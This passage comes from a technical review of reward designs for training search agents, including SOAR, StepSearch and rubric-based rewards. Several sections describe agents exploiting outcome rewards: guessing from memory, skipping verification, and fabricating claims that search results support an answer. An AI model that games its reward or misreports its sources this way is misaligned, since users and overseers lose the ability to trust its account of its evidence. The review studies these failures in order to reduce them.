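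Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model on 2WikiMultihopQA and tested it on all seven question sets. The average F1 was 58.6 with rewarded evidence, 57.2 with no evidence step, and 53.8 when the agent wrote evidence but earned no reward for it. The unrewarded step lowered F1 most on HotpotQA, to 53.7, compared with 61.9 with no evidence step and 64.4 with the full method. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model was trained, it lowered F1 by only one point. One explanation is that the outcome reward was enough to teach the model to write usable evidence for familiar questions, but the skill did not transfer to other question sets.

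Unrewarded evidence hurt R-Search, whereas an unrewarded extract helped AutoRefine. This may be because AutoRefine's extracts can improve later searches and R-Search's cannot. R-Search also started from a stronger agent, which scored 39.6 F1 on MuSiQue without evidence, so the extra step had less to improve. The 1.4-point average gain from rewarded evidence could be chance, since the test scores are consistent with samples of about 500 questions per set. The harm from unrewarded evidence is better established, though that version also lost the small reward for formatting the evidence correctly.

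The extracts contained useful information. An untrained Llama-3.2-3B scored 39.4 F1 on MuSiQue when Zhao and colleagues gave it the extracts, compared with 10.1 when it answered after one ordinary search. But the agent had finished its research by then, and its evidence could already state the answer.

### OThink-SRR1

AutoRefine and R-Search leave the documents in the transcript, so a distractor can still mislead the agent after it has written a good extract. In *OThink-SRR1* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a query, reads five passages, and extracts what is relevant to the question and the current query. The program then deletes the passages, and the agent continues from its extract.

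Liang and colleagues base the reward on whether the last set of documents contains the correct answer, whether the last extract does, and how many searches the agent made. The table applies their formula to the Kafka question. The search bonus is 0.2 for an agent that makes few searches and falls to zero at the limit of five.

| Last documents contain "Vltava" | Last extract contains "Vltava" | Final answer | Reward |
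|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Vltava | 1.6 plus search bonus |
| Yes | Yes | Pike River | 0.6 plus search bonus |
| Yes | No | Vltava | 0.3 plus search bonus |
| No | No | Vltava | 0.1 |

An agent that extracts the answer but then gets the question wrong receives a higher reward than one that answers correctly without extracting it. This gives the agent a strong reason to put the answer in its extract and removes most of the reward for answering from memory. It also discourages the agent from checking its answer. If the agent finds the Vltava and then searches again to confirm that Kafka wrote the novel, the last documents may not mention the river, in which case its reward falls to 0.1. As in AutoRefine, the extracts for earlier hops receive no direct reward.

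OThink-SRR1's 7B agent averaged 36.3% exact match (EM) on the four multi-hop datasets, compared with 35.4% for ReSearch and 31.9% for Search-R1. Its lead was larger with 3B models, where it averaged 28.6% and the next best, Search-R1, averaged 25.1%. At 7B, its main benefit was efficiency, as it made 2.35 searches per question and processed 4,271 tokens, while ReSearch made 3.42 searches and processed 8,045 tokens. Some of the reduction in tokens comes from making fewer searches.

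Liang and colleagues did not test a version that kept the documents or skipped the extract, so their results cannot separate the effect of filtering from that of the search penalty or the rest of the reward. Deletion does work well in one printed example, which asks for the 1900 population of the city in the same county as Eric Marcus Municipal Airport. The agent's first extract was "Pima County, Arizona", its second gave Tucson's population as 7,531, and it answered correctly. ReSearch found the same figure, searched for it again, and answered "Tucson".

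Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the extract sometimes omits critical information, especially when the details are subtle or scattered across documents. Deletion makes these omissions more harmful. If the agent's extract from the film page names Welles but omits Kafka, the agent can recover the missing name only by searching again, which the search penalty discourages.

### D2Plan

*D2PLAN* (Luo, Wu and Feng, 2026) divides the work between two models. The Reasoner breaks the question into sub-questions and writes the queries. The Purifier reads the five passages that each query returns and reports back to the Reasoner, which does not receive the passages themselves.

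For the Kafka question, each hop would be one sub-question. With each query, the Reasoner sends the sub-question it is working on. The Purifier's prompt contains only this sub-question and the passages. The Purifier must decide whether any passage helps to answer the sub-question and, if so, list the necessary facts in sentences that make sense on their own, with names instead of pronouns. If nothing is relevant, it summarises each passage in a line. After three failed searches, the Reasoner revises its plan.

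Judging passages against the sub-question solves the Prague problem. When the sub-question is "Where was Franz Kafka born?", Prague is the answer, so the Purifier should keep it. However, the Purifier cannot detect an error in the plan. If the Reasoner asks "Who wrote *The Trial*?" without specifying the novel, "Orson Welles" is a reasonable answer from the film page. The Purifier will then correctly report that Welles was born in Kenosha.

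The Purifier may also fill gaps with information from the sub-question. In one example, the sub-question was which element, discovered in 1791, is abundant in the Basibasy mine in Madagascar. The Purifier reported that William Gregor discovered titanium in 1791 and that titanium is abundant in the mine. Luo and colleagues do not print the passages behind this report, but the excerpts from Search-R1's search for the same mine never mention the mine. The Purifier may therefore have reworded the question to produce its claim about the mine. This did no harm here because titanium was correct.

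Luo and colleagues trained the Purifier without reinforcement learning. They had a stronger model, qwen-max, play both roles, and kept the runs that searched at least once and reached the correct answer. They trained the Purifier on 11,255 examples from these runs, then froze it while reinforcement learning improved the Reasoner's planning. The Purifier still affects that stage, because a rollout that ends in a wrong answer can earn partial credit for revising its plan if the Purifier judges that the next search found relevant text. If the Purifier accepts a distractor, the Reasoner can therefore be rewarded for finding it.

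To measure the Purifier's contribution, Luo and colleagues trained a Reasoner on raw passages and then added different Purifiers at test time. They used FRAMES, a set of 824 multi-hop questions, and had a language model judge the answers.

| Purifier | Accuracy | Average context, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 5,180 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained for the task | 26.7% | 1,724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 27.3% | 1,979 |
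| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 29.5% | 1,883 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, not trained for the task | 28.9% | 1,758 |
| Qwen-Max, not trained for the task | 32.2% | 2,073 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that small models need training to filter well. The evidence is weak, because the untrained 7B model answered only four fewer questions correctly than the system with no Purifier, and the trained one answered 19 more. They also stress a 7.6-point gain on questions with five or more hops, but there are only 92 such questions, so the gain is seven correct answers. The 41 extra correct answers with Qwen-Max are better evidence that a good extract helps, and suggest the quality of the model writing it matters. The test may understate the Purifier's value, since this Reasoner had never trained on extracts.

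The savings are clearer. The trained 7B Purifier cut the Reasoner's context by nearly two thirds and reduced total running time from 432 to 381 seconds, even though it added a second model to run.

Luo and colleagues also classified the first error in failed runs and report that 63% of failures in earlier systems involved "reasoning hijacking by peripheral evidence". This category also includes runs in which the agent recognised that its results were irrelevant, reworded the query and still found nothing. D2Plan reduced the failures in which the agent reasoned from irrelevant results without retrying, while unsuccessful retries became relatively more common. In one of these, the agent needed the distance from Clarksville to Nashville. The copy of Wikipedia had lost the number, and the Purifier correctly reported that no passage gave it. The Reasoner searched again, then fabricated an answer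 of "95 miles" when the correct figure was 45.

### QREF

QREF, by Chen and colleagues, adds two models to an already trained search agent. One rewrites the agent's queries and the other filters the search results.

Chen and colleagues trained the query-rewriting model first on GPT-5.2's rewrites and then with reinforcement learning on live web searches. For each search in the training data, they listed the names that the agent needed to find at that step, and ran both the agent's queries and the rewritten ones. A name scored 1 if only the rewritten queries found it, 0.1 if both did, −0.2 if neither did, and −0.8 if only the original queries did. The reward is the average over the names. If the agent's query returned only pages about the film and the rewritten query returned several that named Kafka, the reward would be 1. Because the list includes intermediate names, this reward covers the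 earlier hops that AutoRefine and OThink-SRR1 leave out.

The filter is Qwen3-8B, prompted without further training. It reads the original question, the agent's current reasoning, the query and a list of results, each with a title, web address and short text, and returns the numbers of the results to keep. Because it only selects results, it cannot introduce a false statement, but it can drop a result the agent needs. The agent never sees dropped results. The filter does not apply to pages the agent opens in full.

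Chen and colleagues tested each part separately on WebSailor-32B, using BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH.

| Version | BrowseComp (1,266 questions) | BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| WebSailor alone | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| With filter only | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| With query rewriting only | 12.9% | 22.8% |
| With both | 17.6% | 25.3% |

Used alone, the filter gained 34 correct answers on BrowseComp but lost 11 on BrowseComp-ZH. With rewritten queries, it helped on both. A plausible explanation is that the filter compares results with the agent's query and reasoning, so errors in either can cause filtering errors. If the query is vague, the filter may discard a useful page that the search happened to return, because it lacks the details that would help it identify relevant pages. The loss on BrowseComp-ZH is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

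In the search for the football defender Djimi Traoré, the agent's rewritten queries returned the right page but also many pages that matched only part of the query, and the agent still wrongly answered "Bristol City". After the filter removed those pages, it answered correctly. This is a single example chosen by Chen and colleagues, but it is consistent with the BrowseComp scores, where adding the filter to rewritten queries raised accuracy by 4.7 points.

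Together, the two parts also improved a stronger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, from 39.9% to 45.6% on BrowseComp and more than halved its number of searches. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the gain was only 0.1 points. The BrowseComp gain depended on training the rewriter. When Chen and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, the agent's score fell to 30.7%. They did not test a trained version of the filter, or test the filter separately on this agent.

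## Rewarding single searches and the use of evidence

An outcome reward gives one score to all the queries and reasoning in a rollout, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserved it. This is the credit assignment problem. QREF instead rewards its query rewriter for each search it improves.

### Two rollouts with the same reward

Suppose that two rollouts answer the Kafka question correctly.

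- In rollout A, as in one attempt from the earlier GRPO example, the agent makes a single search, gets the page about Orson Welles's film and answers "Vltava" from memory.
- In rollout B, the first search returns the same film page. The agent searches for the novel instead, finds Kafka's page, which gives Prague as his birthplace, and then finds the Vltava on a page about Prague.

Rollouts A and B both earn a reward of 1. If the other two rollouts in their group of four fail, A and B each get an advantage of +1. The update therefore reinforces the guess in A as strongly as the research in B. Within B, it reinforces the query that fetched the film page as strongly as the two queries that made up for it.

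Over many questions, the credit for bad queries should partly average out, but the credit for guessing does not, because a model that already knows the answer will usually guess right.

*SOAR* gives a real case that resembles rollout A. The question asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. Search-R1 retrieved three documents that covered the price, the date and the transfer ceremonies, but not the place of signing. It wrote that, according to the search results, the signing took place in Paris. The answer is correct and would earn the full reward.

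*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such gaps are. A judge model decided whether the reasoning after each set of search results drew on those results. For the 7B Search-R1 agent, it did so 68.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA. A version trained with the same outcome reward plus a format reward was just as accurate on both sets, but its reasoning drew on the results only 24.1% and 23.6% of the time.

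The low scores don't prove that the second agent ignored its documents, because the judge's scores are based only on what the agent writes. On Natural Questions, that agent's last piece of reasoning contained its answer only 3% of the time, so it may have written very little before answering. Xu and colleagues then rewarded agents for reasoning that followed from the evidence. These agents scored about 14% higher than a comparable Search-R1 agent on using the search results, with no loss of accuracy.

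### A bonus for retrieving the answer

The most obvious remedy is to reward a rollout for finding the right document, even if the answer is wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this in their follow-up to Search-R1. They checked whether the correct answer appeared as a string anywhere in the retrieved passages, and set the reward to

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{answer right, format right} \\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{answer right, format wrong} \\ \lambda_f + \lambda_r & \text{answer wrong, format right, answer string retrieved} \\ \lambda_f & \text{answer wrong, format right, string not retrieved} \\ 0 & \text{answer wrong, format wrong} \end{cases}$$

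Here $\lambda_f$ is the format reward and $\lambda_r$ the retrieval bonus, which they set to 0.1. The table shows EM for base models.

| Model and method | Average, no bonus | Average, bonus | MuSiQue, no bonus | MuSiQue, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |

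The bonus lowered the average in three of four cases and the MuSiQue score in all four. Larger bonuses, which Jin and colleagues tried with the 7B model and PPO, lowered accuracy further. They suggest that the outcome reward already teaches an agent to write good queries, since a good query makes a right answer more likely. They also suggest that the string check pulls the agent away from the search habits it would otherwise learn.

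The details of the bonus suggest other reasons. It does not distinguish rollout A from rollout B, because a right answer earns 1 regardless of what the agent retrieved. It does not cover the earlier hops, so finding Prague earns nothing. It also rewards rollouts that retrieved the answer but still got the question wrong. If all four rollouts fail in the correct format and only one retrieved "Vltava", GRPO magnifies the bonus into an advantage of +1.73, as it does with AutoRefine's small extract reward. The update then reinforces everything in that rollout, including the misreading. AutoRefine's reward at least requires the agent to copy the answer into its extract.

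### Rewarding what a search adds

StepSearch, a training method from 2025, gives each search its own reward. It uses MuSiQue questions, for which the gold documents are known, and GPT-4o wrote reference queries for each hop. The reward for search $t$ is the new information it found minus a penalty for repetition:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(c_i^t - m_i^t,\, 0\big) \;-\; \frac{\text{documents already seen}}{k}$$

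There are $n$ gold documents, and the search returns $k$ documents. The value $c_i^t$ is the greatest similarity between gold document $i$ and any document from this search, and $m_i^t$ is the greatest similarity from earlier searches. The similarity depends on shared words, and rare words count more. At the end of the rollout, the agent also earns the F1 score of its answer and a bonus if its queries resemble the reference queries.

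Suppose the gold documents for the Kafka question are the pages on the novel, on Kafka and on Prague. The film page shares many words with the page on the novel. If their similarity is 0.4, the search that fetched the film page earns 0.4/3, or 0.13, even though that page misled the agent. A search can therefore earn credit for a hard distractor because it resembles the right page. The penalty for repeated pages can also cancel the reward for a useful search. With three gold documents and three results per search, finding one gold document for the first time earns at most 1/3, and each repeated page subtracts 1/3. If rollout B's second search finds Kafka's page but also returns the film page again, its reward is about zero. Since reworded queries often return pages the agent has already seen, a search that corrects an earlier mistake can easily earn little or no reward.

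StepSearch nevertheless reports large gains. The table shows EM averaged over the four multi-hop sets, for base models trained with PPO on the same questions.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| Full method | 29.4% | 36.2% |
| Outcome reward plus information gain | 29.8% | not tested |
| Outcome reward plus repetition penalty | 19.0% | not tested |
| Full method without information gain | not tested | 34.0% |
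| Full method without repetition penalty | not tested | 31.5% |

For the 3B model, the reward for new information accounts for the whole gain. The penalty has very little effect alone, but removing it reduced the 7B model's performance more than removing the information reward did. These results are consistent only if the penalty helps by steering agents that already earn a reward for new information.

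The 3B gain probably overstates the value of step rewards. The 3B model trained with only an outcome reward scored 9.0% on MuSiQue. Jin and colleagues raised a similar model from 4.9% to 15.0% with a format reward alone, so some of StepSearch's gain may come from teaching a small base model to search at all. At 7B, StepSearch averaged 36.2% and Search-R1 35.5%, though StepSearch trained on about 19,000 questions and Search-R1 on about 170,000.

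### Moving credit within a successful rollout

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, leave the outcome reward alone and change how the update distributes it. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, reads each search in a rollout and checks two things: whether the results contain relevant evidence that earlier results did not, and whether the agent's reasoning is correct. The search gets $p_t = 1$ if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. In a successful rollout with $T-1$ searches and an overall advantage $A$, search $t$ gets

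$$A_t = A \cdot c_t \cdot (T-1), \qquad c_t = \frac{e^{\alpha p_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T-1} e^{\alpha p_s}}$$

The final answer keeps the advantage $A$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly credit concentrates on searches that pass. Wang and colleagues set it to infinity, so searches that fail get no credit. In rollout B, the film search fails and the other two pass, so the weights $c_t$ are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The film search's advantage falls from 1 to 0, and the other two rise from 1 to 1.5.

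The formula doesn't help with rollout A. Its only search fails the check but still gets a weight of 1 and the full advantage, because the weights must add up to one. The method moves credit between searches without changing the total, so it cannot give less credit to a lucky guess.

Wang and colleagues still give every search in a failed rollout equal credit. They argue that a sensible query may fail because the collection lacks the document or the retriever cannot find it, so blaming particular searches would add errors. This is reasonable when search results are noisy, but it means that good queries in a failed rollout get the same penalty as bad ones.

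They tested the method on 400 questions that a 72B model had failed, with instructions not to answer from memory. They ran each question four times. Average EM rose from 29.88% to 31.38% for Qwen3-8B and from 21.00% to 22.31% for Qwen3-1.7B. These are relative gains of 5.0% and 6.3%, or only about six and five questions. The 8B model's score on HotpotQA did not change, and its largest gain was on Bamboogle (31.5% to 37.0%), which apparently has only 50 questions in this test.

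The tests of the method's parts are another reason for caution. The 8B model scored 29.19% when Wang and colleagues removed the evidence check and 28.56% when they removed the reasoning check, both lower than with ordinary GRPO. Either judging with only one check hurts performance, or differences of one or two points on this test are mostly due to chance.

One printed example shows an agent coping with a hard distractor. The question was when the man who was president of Notre Dame in 2012 began his term. Before training, the agent answered 2004 after reading that he became president-elect in April of that year. After training, it sent two queries at once, found a page that gave 2005 as the start of his term, and answered 2005.

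### Rewarding a complete chain of evidence

A reward can also depend on whether the agent shows how it knows the answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, have a model break each training question into statements with blanks to fill in, which they call rubrics. The Kafka question would give three: X wrote *The Trial*, X was born in Y, and Z flows through Y. The agent ends its rollout with an explanation that cites web pages, and a judge model checks it in three steps:

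1. The explanation must name the person or place that fills each blank.
2. The cited pages must support the completed statement.
3. A chain of supported statements must link the statement to the final answer.

The rubric score $R_r$ is the share of statements that pass. If $R_o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the full reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\, R_o\, \hat{R}_r$$

where $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric score divided by the highest score in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Rollout B passes all three statements and earns 1. In rollout A, the agent might cite the film page to support Kafka's authorship, but nothing it read supports the other two statements, so no chain reaches the Vltava. It earns 0.7. If the other two rollouts fail, B gets an advantage of +1.31 and A gets +0.63. The update still reinforces the guess, but only about half as much.

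Multiplying the rubric score by $R_o$ matters because it withholds rubric rewards from wrong answers. Without it, the agent that followed Welles to Kenosha could cite pages for every step, connect all its statements to "Pike River", and get full marks on the rubrics for a consistent chain about the wrong man. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric rewards to wrong answers as well, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.7% of ordinary GRPO. They attribute the drop to wrong rollouts receiving positive advantages when a group has few right answers.

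The experiments started with models that had already learned to search from worked examples. They compared ordinary GRPO with the modified version on four sets of hard research tasks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
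| 4B, outcome reward | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| 4B, outcome and rubrics | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 24.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| 30B, outcome reward | 18.9% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| 30B, outcome and rubrics | 24.8% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% |

These scores come from tests that allowed 128,000 tokens of context, twice the training limit. In tests at the training limit, the outcome reward improved both models on every set, but with the larger context it helped little and sometimes hurt. According to Zhang and colleagues, this happened because agents trained with the outcome reward made fewer and fewer tool calls and tended to settle on an answer from the last few hops without checking the other clues. After this training, the 30B agent's explanations satisfied 4.0 of about ten rubrics per question, compared with 4.5 before reinforcement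 learning and 5.2 after training with rubric rewards.

This is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach shortcuts as well as fail to discourage them. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.3$ by comparing scores on the same four benchmarks. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 4B model still beat ordinary GRPO on all four, but its gain on GAIA fell from nine points to about one.

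### Why later rewards did better

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, published in October 2026, compared several kinds of credit under the same conditions. They built 14,000 questions from Wikipedia and a database of facts, recording the sub-questions, which ones depend on which, and the passages that answer them. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and three different signals. Evidence coverage is the share of sub-questions whose passages the agent has retrieved so far:

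$$\phi(t) = \frac{\text{sub-questions with all their passages retrieved by search } t}{\text{all sub-questions}}$$

A stricter version of coverage counts a sub-question only once the agent has also retrieved the evidence for the sub-questions it depends on. In one example, the agent found the king who reigned in Burma from 1171 to 1174 and the dynasty of another king, but no page showing that one was the other's father, so ordinary coverage was 2/3 and strict coverage was 1/3. The third signal, answer match, becomes 1 once the correct answer appears in a retrieved document. Jin and colleagues tried a similar bonus.

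A search earns credit $e_t$ only if it raises the signal above its previous maximum, so repeated evidence earns nothing. Huang and colleagues used this credit in two ways. They either added it to the reward for the whole rollout,

$$R = \text{F1} + 0.25 \sum_t e_t$$

or gave it only to the query that earned it:

$$A_{\text{query}} = A_{\text{rollout}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{L}{Q}\; z(e_t)$$

Here $z(e_t)$ compares the search with those at the same step in other rollouts of the same question, the way GRPO compares rewards. $L$ is the length of the whole search command, and $Q$ is the length of the query inside it.

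Suppose the first search in rollouts A and B finds the film page, while the first search in the two failed rollouts finds the page on the novel. In Huang and colleagues' version of GRPO, the outcome alone gives every query in A and B an advantage of +0.87 and every query in the failed rollouts −0.87. Comparing the first searches gives −0.87 to A and B and +0.87 to the failed rollouts. If the search command is twice as long as the query, the two terms cancel. The update then neither reinforces the film query nor penalizes the good queries in the rollouts that failed later.

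The table shows average F1 on 3,197 questions from the seven usual test sets, where the outcome reward alone gave 51.25.

| Signal | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the query | Credit to the wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Strict coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

For the last column, they shuffled the credits among rollouts, which kept the total the same but gave credit to the wrong searches. This removed most of the gain for coverage and made answer match worse than no extra credit, so credit has to reach the search that earned it. The gains were larger on multi-hop questions, where coverage credit to the query raised F1 from 46.26 to 51.07.

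Unlike the bonus from Jin and colleagues, answer match helped here, even as a reward for the whole rollout. The gain of 1.4 points is small enough to be partly chance, but the two designs also differ in an important way. Jin and colleagues paid the bonus only for wrong answers, whereas Huang and colleagues also paid it for right ones, so an answer found in a document earns more than one from memory. Applied to rollouts A and B, the rewards compare as follows, with 1 as the reward for a right answer:

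| Reward | Rollout A (guess) | Rollout B (research) | Credit for B's film query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | Same as B's good queries |
| Retrieval bonus for wrong answers | 1 | 1 | Same as B's good queries |
| Answer match or coverage, whole rollout | 1 | 1.25 | Same as B's good queries |
| Citation-aware rubrics | 0.7 | 1 | Same as B's good queries |
| Contribution weighting | 1 | 1 | None |
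| Answer match or coverage, per query | 1 | 1 | None, or less than B's good queries |

The retrieval bonus is the only addition in the table that treats the two rollouts exactly as the outcome reward does. It affects only rollouts that failed.

The training questions also differ. Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions have one or two hops, while more than half of the questions Huang and colleagues built have three or four. On a one-hop question, the outcome is nearly enough to judge whether the search was good, so a step reward adds little. The methods that did better also use more information, such as labelled passages for each hop or a large judge model, whereas the retrieval bonus requires only the answer.

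Step credit helps mainly by separating good searches from bad ones in groups whose rollouts have different outcome scores, which already give the agent a learning signal. This matters more than its other purpose, which is to give the agent something to learn from when every rollout fails. When Huang and colleagues limited coverage credit to groups with different outcome scores, F1 fell only from 54.34 to 54.02. When they limited it to groups whose rollouts all had the same score, F1 fell to 52.07.

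Huang and colleagues also tested their best agent on 1,200 held-out questions. It retrieved 32.0% of the labelled evidence, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on outcomes alone. At each level of evidence retrieved, the two agents' answers were about equally good. The step reward seems to have taught the agent to find more of the evidence, but there is little sign that it taught the agent to use evidence better. The comparison is rough, since the questions at each level differ between the agents and many share evidence with the training set.

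### Separating recalled facts from retrieved ones

SOAR (October 2026) deals with the other half of the problem, which is whether the agent used what it found. Its designers argue that evidence fabrication grows during training because the outcome reward cannot distinguish a fact from memory and a fact from a document. SOAR makes the agent record the difference, in these steps:

1. The agent writes a query, and the retriever returns three documents from Wikipedia.
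2. The same model receives the query in a separate prompt, without the reasoning so far, and lists a fixed number of facts from memory. The instructions forbid guessing.
3. The program puts both sets into the transcript, labelled "internal" and "external".
4. The agent compares them and either searches again or prepares an answer.
5. Just before answering, it declares whether its answer comes from the internal or the external source.

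Training uses GRPO with five rollouts per question and the reward

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{match}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for an exact match and $R_{\text{match}}$ is 1 if the answer appears in the source the agent declared. A stronger check by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average EM only from 41.60% to 41.87%, so the designers kept the cheaper string check.

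In the Kafka example, the external source might contain only the film page while the internal one says that Franz Kafka wrote *The Trial*. The agent then encounters the conflict at the first hop, when it still has searches left. In a published example, the question asked which of two films came out first. Search-R1 found one film's date, supplied 1978 from memory, and answered wrongly. The SOAR agent detected that a date was missing, searched again, and found that the films came out in 1992 and 2002.

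To measure fabrication, a judge model (GPT-5.6 Sol) judged whether each agent's reasoning was based on the information in its transcript. A manual check matched its judgments in 197 of 200 cases. The table shows the fabrication rates for 3B models.

| Agent | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| SOAR without the match reward | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
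| SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

In the SOAR paper's results, separating the sources accounted for 9.3 points of this 12-point improvement, and the match reward accounted for the other 2.7. These results don't support the paper's claim that the match reward was the main driver.

Part of the larger drop may also come from how the judge works. It is instructed to check whether the reasoning depends on facts in the information block, which in SOAR contains recalled facts as well as documents. If the judge saw the block as the agent did, an answer from memory would count as fabrication for Search-R1 but as grounded for SOAR. In the Louisiana example, a recalled line saying that France and the United States signed in Paris would be enough for the answer to count as grounded. The agent has become more open about its sources, which is useful, but its reliance on memory may have fallen less than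 the figures suggest.

The match reward has gaps too. It rewards the agent for labeling its source accurately, so an answer from memory earns the full reward if the recalled facts contain it. It checks only the final answer, so the agent could invent Kafka's birthplace and still earn the reward if a document names the Vltava. Wrong answers can also earn it, as would the one the agent copied from a page about Kenosha, "Pike River". If all four rollouts in a group answer wrongly in the correct format, and only one gives an answer that appears in its declared source, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73.

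SOAR also improved accuracy. The 3B model averaged 41.4% EM on the seven test sets, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1 and 38.6% for AutoRefine. At 7B, the figures were 44.8%, 41.5% and 42.5%. On the multi-hop sets, the 3B model averaged 29.4% with neither part of the method, 31.9% with separate sources and 33.3% with both. On MuSiQue, the match reward did not help (18.7% with it, 19.2% without). The designers repeated the tests four times and found very little variation, but they only resampled the answers and did not repeat the training. The SOAR scores in that analysis also exactly match those of the version trained with the Claude check, so they probably don't describe the standard method.

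### Training on false documents

The SOAR designers corrupted 5% of the training samples by choosing questions that the model could answer from memory and replacing the correct evidence with misleading text. As with gaps in the document collection, the outcome reward then favours answering from memory, and the model can carry this habit over to questions where its memory is wrong.

| Agent | Fabrication, clean training | Fabrication, 5% corrupted | EM, clean training | EM, 5% corrupted |
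|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 18.23% | 41.5% | 37.6% |
| IKEA | 13.19% | 14.98% | 40.2% | 36.4% |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 4.38% | 44.8% | 42.9% |

IKEA is an agent trained to search only when its own knowledge falls short. The fabrication rates match those of the 3B models and the accuracy figures match those of the 7B models, so the columns describe different agents. Fabrication rose by 2.15 points for Search-R1 and 0.33 points for SOAR, but the relative increases, 13% and 8%, are much closer. The accuracy results are more convincing. SOAR lost 1.9 points, while the others lost nearly four. On multi-hop questions, SOAR lost 3.0 points and Search-R1 lost 5.2.

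The test suits SOAR particularly well because it corrupts documents only on questions the model answers correctly from memory, and SOAR puts the remembered facts next to the false documents at every search. A harder test would corrupt documents on questions the model cannot answer from memory, so the agent would have to search again to notice the error.

### Penalties for extra searches

Several methods reduce the reward when an agent searches more than it needs to. OTC, from 2025, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with each tool call. StepSearch's repetition penalty and OThink-SRR1's search bonus also discourage extra searches. The aim is to save time and keep repeated text out of the transcript.

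A penalty that only counts searches makes the credit problem worse. Suppose each search multiplies the reward by 0.9. Rollout A makes one search and gets 0.90, while rollout B makes three and gets 0.73. After a useless result, the agent does better by guessing than by searching again, and training favours answers that need the least evidence.

A penalty on searching takes away more reward when results are noisy, because the agent has to search more often. If a search finds what a hop needs 80% of the time, an agent that keeps trying needs 1.25 searches per hop on average, or 3.75 for three hops. If a search succeeds only half the time, the agent needs six for three hops. An agent trained with the penalty on a clean collection would be inclined to stop before making that many.

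Outcome training can reduce searching even without a penalty for it, as Zhang and colleagues saw when their agents' tool calls fell. Methods that improved on outcome training often led to more searching. Tool calls rose during training with rubric rewards, and the agent with coverage credit made 2.55 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for the outcome-only agent. But searching less does not always give worse results, as the comparison of OThink-SRR1 with ReSearch showed, although OThink-SRR1 used a clean copy of Wikipedia.

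Other methods try to assess whether a search was needed. Search Wisely (2025) distinguishes over-search, where the agent looks up something it already has, from under-search, where it skips a search it needed. Its training method favours correct answers from rollouts in which the model was confident about its queries. This may reduce aimless searching, but an agent can also be confident in a query based on an earlier mistake, such as looking up Welles's birthplace after taking him for the author of *The Trial*.

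Huang and colleagues briefly describe HiPRAG, which evaluates whether each search was necessary and adds a bonus to the outcome and format rewards. The bonus depends on the share of steps at which the agent made the right choice, so skipping a necessary search lowers it, as does making an unnecessary one. This reduces the risk of stopping too early, provided that the judge can recognise when a search is necessary. Rollout B needed a second search for the author, but a judge that accepts the film page as an answer would consider that search redundant.

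## Noticing an unhelpful search and correcting it

An agent that has mistaken Orson Welles for the author of *The Trial* can still reach the correct answer, the Vltava, if it notices the mistake. It has to retrieve a page that names Kafka, open and read it, replace Welles with Kafka, and answer before it runs out of searches. It can fail at any of these steps, and helping it with one may not help with the others.

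Liu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of their six BrowseComp-Plus agents by whether the agent had retrieved the evidence. For five of the six, it more often had not. In some of these runs, the agent retrieved no evidence documents at all, so it was probably following a wrong idea throughout. In others, it retrieved part of the evidence but no gold document, and a better last query might have been enough.

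### Where recovery breaks down

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the later points separately on the same benchmark. They asked each model questions without any documents and kept its wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier guess and let the model search. The agents were two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Each search listed five pages with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent could open any of them. It had up to 20 rounds.

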